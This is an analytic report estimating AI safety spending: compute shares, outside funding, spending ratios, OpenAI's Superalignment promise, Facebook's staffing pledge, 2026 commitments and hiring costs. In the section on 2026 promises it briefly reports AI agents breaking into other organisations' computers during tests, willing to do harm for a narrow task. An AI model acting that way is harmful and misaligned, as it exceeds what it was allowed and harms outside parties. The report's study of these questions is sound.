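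thezvi puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. If 3 to 4.5 percent of that went to safety, it would come to $24 billion to $36 billion over the life of the contracts, though no one has promised this money. A fixed percentage of compute could soon become a very large safety budget, possibly larger than the present field would know how to use.

Anthropic buys most of its compute under these multi-year contracts, which it signs well before the chips go into service, according to the passages of the filing that Gan quotes. To double its safety compute next month, the company would therefore have to take most of the additional compute from customers or from capability research.

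### How OpenAI and others divide their compute

In studies that Gan collects, Epoch AI has estimated what share of two companies' compute spending went to research and development. These estimates include safety research but don't show it separately.

| Company and period | Use | Share of compute spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Research and development | About 75% | Epoch AI, cited by Gan |
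| OpenAI, 2025 | Research and development | About 50% | Epoch AI, cited by Gan |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Research and development | About 60% | Epoch AI, cited by Gan |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Everything except paying customers | At least 62% | Gan, from the accounts |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Everything except paying customers | At least 73% | Gan, from the accounts |

The two Anthropic figures for 2025 are fairly consistent. Epoch AI made its estimate before Anthropic published its accounts, and the accounts are compatible with that estimate once free users and internal use are subtracted from the 62 percent. This is some reason to trust the estimates for OpenAI, which can't be checked the same way because the table has no public accounts for it.

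OpenAI's research share seems to have fallen between 2024 and 2025, while the share of Anthropic's spending that doesn't go to serving paying customers seems to have risen afterwards. That increase is surprising because Anthropic says it has had more demand than it could serve. Gan infers that Anthropic is selling less than customers would buy in order to keep chips for research, and so must value an hour of research compute above the revenue that hour would earn. If so, a safety team asking for more chips is competing with the use the company values most.

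When a company uses a smaller share of its compute for research, safety's share of total compute falls even if safety keeps the same share of research compute. For example, if OpenAI had given safety 6 percent of its research compute in both 2024 and 2025, safety's share of all its compute would have fallen from 4.5 percent to 3 percent.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, based on the total electric power capacity OpenAI had disclosed for its data centres. If half of that computing power went to research, each percentage point of research compute was equivalent to about 8,500 H100s. A safety team with 6 percent would have had the equivalent of 51,000, but the percentage OpenAI gave to safety is unknown.

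Epoch AI is less certain about Anthropic's computing power, but suggests it is significantly less than OpenAI's and probably still over 1 million H100-equivalents. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are even harder to estimate, because their parent companies own the chips and also use them for other things. Even if either laboratory announced what share goes to safety, outsiders would have trouble converting it into an amount of computing power.

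### Counting publications instead

Companies publish research, so the share of their papers that are about safety can serve as an imperfect substitute for safety's share of compute and money. The LessWrong post *how much of ai labs research is safety* applies this measure to the company posts and papers mentioned in section 1. The OpenAI posts start in 2016, the Anthropic posts in 2021, and the index of DeepMind papers only in 2023.

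For each title, Gemini-Flash-3, a Google language model, estimated the probabilities that the research was about safety, capabilities, or something else. The author rounded the safety probability to yes or no, then fitted a curve for each company to estimate the probability that an item published on a given date was about safety. Each curve is made of connected straight lines, with a band showing the uncertainty.

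Rounding each probability to zero or one discards much of the information that makes the classification useful. Suppose the model gives ten titles about human feedback a 40 percent chance each of being safety research. Adding up the probabilities gives four safety papers, but rounding them first gives none. If each title had a 60 percent chance, rounding would give ten. Work on human feedback was the largest group in the 2024 survey by Delaney and colleagues and is the most likely to have such vague titles, so the results could be sensitive to small changes in the probabilities the model assigns.

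The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so if the model sorts one post differently, that year's safety share changes by about 17 percentage points. A curve smooths out these jumps by using the years on either side, but it adds no new information. The author also advises discounting the difference between Google DeepMind and the other two companies, because a list of papers covers different material from a company blog.

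Even a perfect classification of papers would be a poor measure of effort. A company has commercial reasons to keep a better training method secret, while a safety paper can help its reputation and gives away less. Safety's share of publications is therefore likely to be higher than its share of the work. Publication counts also err in the other direction, because they miss safety staff who publish nothing, like the filter engineer in section 2. Titles also don't show whether an experiment used eight chips or eight thousand. Publication counts are useful for tracking which subjects a company chooses to publish on, but they are little help in estimating its budget.

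### Money from outside the companies

Charities and governments pay for much of the safety research that happens outside frontier developers. In February 2025, for example, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest charitable funder, set out to award about $40 million for technical safety research over five months. That July, the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million (about $20 million) fund for outside researchers. Together, these commitments equal about one month of Anthropic's spending on safety compute at the rate estimated above for the second quarter of 2026.

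These are only two programmes, and total outside funding is hard to find because many groups publish accounts late or not at all, but the headcounts in section 2 allow a rough estimate. McAleese counted 604 technical FTEs in September 2025, of whom about 514 worked outside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. If each of those 514 cost between $250,000 and $500,000 a year, including an office and some compute, their work cost about $130 million to $260 million a year. If McAleese missed half the field, as one commenter suggested he might have, the range would double.

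| Group | Basis | Estimated spending a year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers outside the four companies, 2025 | 514 FTEs at $250,000 to $500,000 | $130 million to $260 million |
| Safety compute at Anthropic, mid-2026 | 3 to 4.5 percent of second-quarter compute spending, over a full year | $670 million to $1 billion |

Charities and governments pay only part of the outside cost, because it includes start-ups such as Goodfire, which have investors, and university groups that draw on ordinary teaching and research budgets. The cost excludes the 500 or so people in policy and advocacy, who would add a similar amount.

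On these estimates, Anthropic's safety compute alone costs several times as much as all the technical researchers outside the companies, even though those researchers far outnumber the safety teams at the four companies. The estimates exaggerate the gap because they are for different dates, and compute spending grew quickly between 2025 and 2026. But even the lowest estimate for Anthropic, $270 million in the first half of 2026, is more than the outside researchers would have cost in a year.

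That doesn't make outside money less useful per dollar. A university group that develops an interpretability method on a small model may need very little compute, and it doesn't have to run safety tests on a product before launch. Outside funders can also pay for subjects that companies neglect, such as the three areas where Delaney and colleagues found few papers and weak incentives. An extra $100 million would make a modest difference to Anthropic's compute budget but could pay for 200 to 400 more outside researchers at the costs assumed here.

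### 100 to 1 and 10,000 to 1

People who argue for more safety funding often say that the world spends 100 times, or even 10,000 times, as much on making AI more capable as on making it safe. They usually cite these ratios without giving a year or saying what is being divided, so it is difficult to trace either one to a calculation.

The 100 to 1 ratio is close to a published estimate, though that estimate is for papers instead of money. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues estimated that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are on safety, which is 32 to 99 other papers for each safety paper. Many of those other papers use AI for medicine or advertising and do little to make frontier models stronger, so the ratio of capability papers to safety papers would be lower.

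For money, Anthropic's figures give a ratio much smaller than 100 to 1. If 6 percent of research compute goes to safety, the rest of the research gets about 16 times as much. All the company's other uses of compute together, including serving customers, get about 21 to 32 times as much as safety. A ratio of 100 to 1 in research compute would require the real safety share to be 1 percent, so Anthropic's labels would have to overstate it sixfold. That seems unlikely, but not impossible given how much research is hard to classify. At a developer that cares less about safety, 100 to 1 could well be right.

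A ratio of 100 to 1 might also be right for the industry as a whole. Anthropic's safety compute and the outside researchers together cost roughly $800 million to $1.3 billion a year. Capability research would have to cost $80 billion to $130 billion a year to reach 100 times that, and more if the total included safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies. Anthropic alone was spending about $11 billion to $17 billion a year on research compute in mid-2026, so all developers together could conceivably spend that much.

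The 10,000 to 1 ratio would require $8 trillion to $13 trillion of capability research a year, which is absurd. At Anthropic alone, it would leave less than $1 million for safety out of the $8.95 billion the company spent on compute in six months. The ratio probably wasn't true in the field's early days either. If about 30 people worked on these problems in 2015, as McAleese's reader remembered, and each cost $200,000, capability research would have had to cost $60 billion that year.

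Carelessly chosen totals can easily produce a ratio of that size. Anthropic's $800 billion of compute commitments, for example, is 20,000 times the $40 million that Open Philanthropy set out to award in 2025. But the commitments cover many years and include chips for customers and for safety, while the $40 million covers five months of grants from one charity. Using all spending on AI data centres as the larger total is also misleading. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so much of that spending has little to do with training stronger models.

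| What is compared | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Other research compute to safety compute, Anthropic, one week of July 2026 | About 16 to 1 |
| All other compute to safety compute, Anthropic, 2026 estimate | About 21 to 1 to 32 to 1 |
| Other AI publications to safety publications, *Science* article, 2024 | 32 to 1 to 99 to 1 |
| Anthropic's compute commitments to one charity's planned grants | 20,000 to 1 |

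Advocates of more safety spending can make their case without the largest of these ratios. The *Science* article asked for a third of research and development budgets, which is a ratio of 2 to 1. If Anthropic applied that share to its research compute without buying more chips, its safety teams would get five to six times the computing power they had in July 2026, and its other research would get about 30 percent less.

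## What companies have promised before and what they delivered

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ten months later it disbanded the team built for that work, and people familiar with the team said the team never received close to that much. Facebook beat its 2017 target of doubling its safety and security staff, but it relied heavily on low-paid contract moderators. In 2026 AI companies mostly promised to transfer existing staff, offer their products for free, or give outsiders access. Few of these promises would add safety researchers to the field.

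### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent systems within four years. Human feedback would not be enough to train such systems, so the team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person and run it on vast amounts of compute. To check their methods, they would deliberately train some models to be misaligned and see whether their tests detected the misalignment.

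This plan needed a lot of chips, so the compute mattered at least as much as the new team. Most of OpenAI's existing alignment researchers joined the team, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023), so much of it was not new staff.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The words "to date" excluded any compute it secured later. The South China Morning Post omitted this limit from a headline, reporting that the effort would take a fifth of OpenAI's compute power. OpenAI also committed the compute to aligning superintelligence rather than to the team itself, and it expected many other teams to contribute.

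OpenAI's post didn't say how much compute the company had secured, and the team didn't know how the promised compute would be spread over the four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said it could have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with the bulk in the fourth.

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute a year when it makes such a promise, and its compute then doubles every year. These are the shares of its compute that safety would get on each reading:

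| Reading of the promise | Year 1 (100 units) | Year 2 (200) | Year 3 (400) | Year 4 (800) | Units over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, including later purchases | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 300 |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 80 |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 20 |
| 1 unit a year, then 17 in the fourth | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 20 |

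Safety researchers would get 15 times as much compute on the first reading as on the last two.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that its compute budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, never came close to 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

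Most of these people said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One said the problem had existed from the start. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its compute.

All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, and he gives no figure for the compute the team received. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. The team very probably got far less than the announcement led people to expect. Whether OpenAI broke the exact words of its promise is harder to establish, because on the last reading in the table, hardly any of the promised compute was due yet.

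OpenAI has until July 2027 to meet the promise, and it could still do so almost without trying, because a fixed amount of compute is a weak promise from a company growing this fast. In the example above, the 20 units are only 2.5 percent of the company's compute in the fourth year. If safety got 6 percent of research compute, as at Anthropic, and research used half of all compute, safety work would use 24 units in that year alone. Some of that would go to work on present models instead of superintelligence, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the figures needed to check.

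### The end of the team

Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure, and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members of the team that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said the company needed to keep raising the level of its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on working out in theory how to make later ones safe. That emphasis is defensible, since a test on an existing model gives a result within weeks. The disbanded team had also planned to study many of its problems on existing models, so the two approaches differed less than they seemed to. Altman and Brockman didn't say how much compute the team had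 received.

More researchers left over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April 2024, estimated that August that about 16 remained of the about 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most valuable human work). *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), which reported his estimate, relies on one former employee's count, but it also names ten people who had left, including Leike and the cofounders Sutskever and John Schulman.

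Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products, though he couldn't speak for all of them. He also said some who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

A promise to hire more researchers can obscure losses like these. If OpenAI had hired 14 safety researchers the following year, it could have announced an increase of almost 90 percent when it had only returned to its earlier number.

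OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times since. In May 2024 it set up a committee to advise on safety and security decisions across all its projects, and in August it added Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board. TechCrunch reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken up another small group, the Mission Alignment team, and reassigned its members. In November OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would assess its safety work from inside the company. It does not seem to have publicly promised any current team a share of its compute, as it once did for the Superalignment team.

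### Facebook's 20,000

In October 2017, Facebook promised to double its safety and security staff, from about 10,000 people to 20,000 by the end of 2018. Its general counsel, Colin Stretch, made the promise to a Senate subcommittee after Russian groups had used the site to try to influence American voters.

Facebook easily beat the target. Casey Newton reported in The Verge in February 2019 that more than 30,000 people were working on safety and security by the end of 2018. About half were content moderators, and the company relied heavily on contractors for that work.

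Facebook's accounts show that it could not have done this with new employees alone. Its entire payroll grew by about 12,400 people between September 2017 and the end of 2018, while its safety and security count grew by about 20,000. Even if every new employee had worked on safety and security, at least 7,600 of the people added to that count must have been contractors or existing employees with new duties.

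Contractors also cost much less. Newton found that moderators at one contractor's site in Phoenix earned $28,800 a year, compared with about $240,000 for the median Facebook employee. At those rates, 10,000 contractors would cost $288 million a year in wages, before the contractor's overheads and profit, and 10,000 Facebook employees would cost $2.4 billion. Even so, Facebook said in 2021 that it had invested more than $13 billion in safety since 2016, on technology as well as people.

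Facebook had good reason to hire moderators, because it had more posts than its existing reviewers could check. An AI company that needs new research could also meet a loosely worded target by hiring moderators, but it would get very little research. Larkfield, the invented company of section 1, has 400 safety, security, moderation and policy staff. It could double that number by hiring 400 moderators at Phoenix wages for about $12 million a year, while 400 researchers would cost $200 million in pay alone.

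### The promises of 2026

In 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests, the companies made a series of new promises.

| Who promised | When | What they committed | New safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Summer | About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work | Probably few |
| OpenAI | September | $1 billion for cyberdefence, mostly subsidised access to its tools | None stated |
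| Six companies | September | The White House Accord, on internal controls and outside checks | None stated |
| ByteDance | October | A new safety team with its own compute | 10 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | October | £100 million each in credits for a British biosecurity laboratory | None stated |
| Nvidia | 2026 | $50 million a year in computing for British safety research | None stated |
| Anthropic | November | More than 100 technical staff moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | Unknown, all transfers |

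Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the break-ins to poor operational security and to two alignment problems: its models reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Moving product engineers to security, one of Anthropic's two transfers, helps with the first cause but does little for the alignment problems, which need people who can change how a model is trained.

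The November transfer is closer to what advocates of more safety hiring want. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. If 100 of them did technical safety research, McAleese's worldwide count would rise by about a sixth.

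Transferring staff has advantages over hiring. They already know the company's models and tools, so they can start within days, and each transfer takes someone off a team that was making models more capable or serving them to customers. But Mathur doesn't say how many will work on alignment and how many on security, or how long they will stay. Anthropic could move them back when the pressure eases, as OpenAI moved the Superalignment team to other work.

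Anthropic announced the transfer along with a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, from November to January. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader considered the staff transfers a real sacrifice. Another asked how anyone could tell whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished a round of initial training and need the chips for the later stages. A third thought an employee would expose a fake delay. That may be true, but employees at OpenAI didn't reveal the Superalignment team's missing compute until the team was gone.

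ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, made the only promise in the table to recruit a stated number of safety researchers. The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reports that ByteDance's research unit, Seed, is recruiting 10 people in China and California for an alignment and preparedness team. Seed also says the team will get compute comparable to what the teams building its frontier models get. That is a strong promise if it means as much compute per researcher, since a capability researcher at Larkfield has four times as much as a safety researcher. If it only means access to the same kind of chips, it commits Seed to little.

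Most of the large sums promised are not cash. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes OpenAI's $1 billion as subsidised access to its cybersecurity tools, with training and technical support, for water utilities, community banks and other essential services. A subsidy like this costs OpenAI less than its face value if serving the customer costs less than the list price, and nothing if the customer never uses the tools. The subsidy could prevent a good deal of harm, and Hendrycks and Mazeika would probably count some of it as systemic safety, but it pays for the use of existing models, not for research on making models safe.

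The British government is putting £100 million ($134 million) into an AI biosecurity laboratory, while OpenAI and Anthropic are each offering £100 million in credits for using their models, according to Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*. OpenAI's credits also cover computing infrastructure. Scientists at the laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines.

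Nvidia's promise is smaller but goes to safety research itself. Its $50 million a year in computing is 5 to 7 percent of section 3's estimate of the cost of Anthropic's safety compute. Researchers outside the companies often have to use small models, so the extra computing could matter more to them than another hundred colleagues.

The White House Accord of 29 September has the most signatories of these promises: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It sets no figure for staff or compute, so a company could comply without hiring any safety researchers. The auditor would be its most useful part for checking a staffing promise, if the companies gave the auditor enough access.

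### What makes a promise checkable

OpenAI promised a percentage over a set period but didn't publish the total it applied to, so even the researchers it was meant for couldn't work out how much they had been promised. Anthropic's estimated 6 percent is clearer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) identifies it as a share of research compute from 13 to 20 July. A promise to raise that share to 12 percent would at least make clear what the percentage applied to.

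A promised total needs a written definition that lists the work it covers and explains how to classify mixed projects, because people can read the same category differently. Two news outlets, for example, disagreed about what one published figure measured. EconoTimes reported that AI-driven research made up about 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute, while Business Today reported the 12 percent as safety's share of the compute within AI-driven research. Facebook's total was clear, but its definition was broad enough to include thousands of contractors.

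A staffing pledge has to include a dated starting count as well as a deadline, since a company could otherwise hire first and announce the target afterwards. An average over a year is harder to manipulate than a count on one day, which a company could inflate by transferring 100 people in December and returning them in January.

The remaining requirement is that someone outside the company can look at the records, and OpenAI has already fallen short of what it promised. In September 2026 Altman said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company. When OpenAI announced its four assessors in November, researchers told Boise State Public Radio that the access was much narrower (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors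 seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages.

One of the four, Apollo Research, said its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

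Anthropic made the same commitment first. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company he runs has begun working with embedded evaluators. But thezvi thinks, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that neither company is giving evaluators full employee-like access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. METR's recent review of Anthropic suggests that a middle course can work. According to WPXI, METR's researchers saw internal data, interviewed staff, and published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

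Checking a staffing promise takes less access than judging whether a model is dangerous, but private interviews are essential. Members of the Superalignment team spoke to Kahn anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. An assessor who had to involve the company before each interview would probably never have heard that the team's requests for chips were refused. With private interviews and access to the quarterly compute budgets, an assessor might have reported the problem in 2023, when the team still existed and could have used the chips.

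For example, Larkfield could promise to raise its research staff in alignment, interpretability, evaluation and safeguards from an average of 120 FTEs in 2027 to 240 in 2028. Security, moderation and policy staff would not count, and each researcher would have at least $830,000 of compute a year, as now. An outside auditor would check the payroll, the compute logs and a sample of what people worked on, interview staff in private, and publish the result even if Larkfield missed its target. Keeping this promise would cost an extra $60 million a year for pay and about $100 million a year for compute.

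## What a large hiring commitment would cost

Hiring 1,000 safety researchers at $1 million each would cost $1 billion a year before compute, or about 1.5 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Giving them chips would probably more than double the cost. $1 billion is about a quarter of the operating profit Anthropic was making in the spring, but the company made an operating loss in the summer. For a small AI company, $1 billion could be more than ten times its revenue.

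### Pay, shares and overhead

The yearly cost of a hiring commitment is

$$C = N \times (p + o + k),$$

where $N$ is the number of people hired and the other terms are yearly costs for each of them: $p$ for pay and equity (shares, or rights to receive them), $o$ for overhead such as offices and recruiting, and $k$ for compute.

Anthropic's accounts give a good idea of $p$. According to Hale (2026), *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, the company spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 employees in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $1.29 million per employee at an annual rate. About $1.1 billion of the quarter's total was share-based pay, so the average employee cost roughly $460,000 a year in cash and $830,000 in shares. Salary ranges in job advertisements normally cover only cash pay, so they would leave out most of this cost.

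The average includes salespeople and office staff, and an experienced safety researcher probably costs more. It is also slightly too low because it is based on the headcount of 5,300 at the end of a quarter of fast growth.

A bigger problem is that the third-quarter accounts left out a large part of employees' equity. Anthropic grants restricted stock units, which turn into shares, usually over four years, if the employee stays. The units also depended on the company going public. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains that Anthropic therefore planned to record no expense for them until the quarter of its share sale. That sale took place in November 2026.

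*Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* puts the RSU expense at $8.2 billion on the day of listing and another $24.1 billion over about two years. Spread evenly, the second amount is about $12 billion a year, or $2.3 million for each of the 5,300 employees. Cash pay brings this to about $2.7 million. That may be too high for a new researcher, because some RSUs go to people who aren't employees and Anthropic could offer new researchers far less than it gave people it was desperate to keep. A reasonable range for $p$ is therefore $500,000, which is little more than cash pay alone, to $2.7 million.

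Issuing shares costs the company no cash, but it slightly reduces existing shareholders' stake. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, so $1 billion of new shares would dilute its owners by less than 0.1 percent. A company with a high share price can therefore use shares to hire many researchers without spending much cash, though the offer becomes less attractive if the price falls.

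The overhead figure of $100,000 to $300,000 per person is an assumption. It would cover an office, equipment, recruiting, and part of managers' and support staff's time. Adding pay and equity brings the total to between $600,000 and $3 million per researcher. The round figure of $1 million is towards the low end of that range and below Anthropic's current average spending per employee.

### What more safety compute would cost

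Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. At that rate, it spends about $39.5 billion a year. If research uses half to three quarters of that, as section 3 assumed, the 6 percent of research compute that went to safety in July costs $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion a year.

| Safety share of research compute | Yearly cost, with total research compute fixed | Chips taken from other research | Cost of buying extra chips instead |
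|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (July 2026) | $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion | None | None |
| 10% | $2.0 billion to $3.0 billion | $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion | $0.9 billion to $1.3 billion |
| 20% | $3.9 billion to $5.9 billion | $2.8 billion to $4.1 billion | $3.5 billion to $5.2 billion |
| 33% | $6.5 billion to $9.8 billion | $5.3 billion to $8.0 billion | $7.9 billion to $11.9 billion |

These amounts are illustrative, because they apply one week's safety share and a research share based mainly on a bound for the first half of the year to third-quarter spending. They are well above section 3's estimate of $670 million to $1 billion because Anthropic's compute bill rose 77 percent between the second and third quarters.

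Part of that rise came from higher prices. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of the third-quarter bill, on compute under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than compute under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It bought the short-term compute because customers wanted more than it could supply, so research may have used a smaller share of compute than before. If so, the lower end of each range is more likely.

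The last two columns show two ways to keep the same promise. Moving existing chips to safety requires no new money but slows the company's other research. Buying new chips spares that research, but the company must buy more chips than it would otherwise have moved, because safety must have a third of the total and each purchase raises that total.

A company that promised to start next month would pay still more. Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, so it would have to buy most of the extra chips at short-term prices. A pledge that took effect after 18 months would cost considerably less.

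The chips could also come from customers. Gan compares the two sources by how much service customers lose for each unit of risk removed, counting the delay to better models as part of their loss. In his model, customers lose less when the chips come from capability research if that research uses more than about 64 percent of compute. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending doesn't go to serving paying customers, but not all of that is research. Capability research alone could be under 64 percent, so the accounts don't show which source is better by this measure.

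By any of these estimates, Anthropic's safety compute costs much more than its safety staff. Olson's 119 people would cost about $150 million a year at the company's average, and twice as many would cost about $310 million. Even the lowest estimate for their compute is almost four times that.

Other AI companies divide their spending between compute and staff in similar proportions. Epoch AI broke down the 2025 spending of MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to publish accounts when they listed their shares. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in nine months, a ratio of 3 to 1. Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in six months, or about 2.5 to 1.

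Researchers also use compute when they hand work to AI systems. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the value of Anthropic's internal use of its model Claude overtook the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding shares, in April 2026. Anthropic valued this usage at customer prices, which are presumably higher than its own costs. But usage was growing so quickly that it has probably become a major cost by either measure.

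### Three sizes of commitment

The compute each new researcher needs could vary widely. In the Anthropic demonstration in section 1, nine AI agents used about $18,000 of compute on one safety problem. A low estimate is about $900,000 of compute a year per researcher, which would cover an experiment of that size every week for 50 weeks.

A high estimate for compute is about $5 million per person, which is the lower estimate of Anthropic's safety compute, $1.2 billion, divided among twice Olson's 119 people. A new hire would probably need less, because the $1.2 billion includes routine tests and monitoring, which wouldn't grow in proportion to the number of researchers.

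| New researchers | Pay, equity and overhead | Compute | Total a year | Share of Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $120 million to $600 million | $180 million to $1 billion | $300 million to $1.6 billion | 0.4% to 2.4% |
| 1,000 | $600 million to $3 billion | $900 million to $5 billion | $1.5 billion to $8 billion | 2% to 12% |
| 5,000 | $3 billion to $15 billion | $4.5 billion to $25 billion | $7.5 billion to $40 billion | 11% to 59% |

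The revenue here is the third quarter's $16.956 billion, which Rijo takes from the company's amended filing, multiplied by four to give $67.8 billion.

Hiring 200 people looks affordable even at the high values, and it would more than double the safety staff that Olson counted at Anthropic. Hiring 1,000 would exceed McAleese's count of technical safety researchers worldwide, and the cost would depend mostly on how much compute the new hires got. Hiring 5,000 would nearly double the company's total workforce. The high compute value is also unrealistic at that size, since $25 billion would be most or all of Anthropic's research compute budget. The company would surely give each person less compute, which might not be enough for useful work. Section 6 discusses whether 5,000 suitable people exist.

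The first year would cost less than the table suggests, because a company that hired at a steady pace from January to December would pay for about half a year of each person's work on average. Spending in later years would be harder to cut, because new employees would expect to stay long enough to receive their shares. A promise to hire 1,000 people at $1 million a year each is therefore closer to a $4 billion commitment over four years.

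OpenAI's revenue is less certain than Anthropic's. In August 2026, the Business Times put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at just over $40 billion. In September, Axios reported that it was close to $70 billion, citing unnamed sources (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). The difference may reflect very fast growth or different ways of measuring. Hiring 1,000 researchers at $1 million each would cost OpenAI about 1.4 percent of its revenue at the higher figure, or about 2.5 percent at the lower one.

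| New researchers at $1 million each, before compute | Anthropic ($67.8 billion a year) | OpenAI (about $70 billion, unconfirmed) | MiniMax (about $71 million in 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.3% of revenue | 0.3% | 2.8 times revenue |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 14 times |
| 5,000 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 71 times |

MiniMax had $53 million of revenue in the first nine months of 2025, or about $71 million a year, and was spending almost six times what it earned. Its revenue has probably grown since, and Chinese researchers may cost much less than $1 million. But even 200 people at $200,000 each would have cost more than half of the $71 million. A company in this position pays its researchers with investors' money, so a fixed number of hires would be a poor rule for the whole industry. A 10 percent increase in MiniMax's staff spending, by contrast, would have cost about $6 million a year.

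Anthropic is growing so fast that the share also depends on how revenue is measured. $1 billion is 2.8 percent of the roughly $35 billion it booked in the twelve months to September, but 1.3 percent of its run rate, which Sacra estimates had reached $80 billion by the end of October.

### Why hiring raises pay for existing staff

A company that wants many more researchers usually has to offer more than it pays now. Its current researchers and those elsewhere then have reason to ask for the same, so some of the new money goes to people who were already doing the work.

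The economist Austan Goolsbee found this effect in American research funding. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), he compared federal research spending with scientists' and engineers' wages in a large national survey. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of trained scientists can't rise quickly. When the government spent more, wages rose significantly, especially in defence-related occupations such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research government funding produces could be 30 to 50 percent too high. Wages also rose at firms that got no government money, which made their research more expensive.

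If a company has $N_0$ researchers at a yearly wage of $w_0$ and has to raise the wage to $w_1$ to hire $N$ more, its added cost is

$$N w_1 + N_0 (w_1 - w_0).$$

At Larkfield, the invented company from section 1, doubling the safety team from 120 to 240 would cost $60 million a year if everyone earned $500,000. If the company had to offer $600,000 instead, the new researchers would cost $72 million, and raising the first 120 to the same pay would cost another $12 million. The total would be $84 million a year, or $700,000 for each researcher added.

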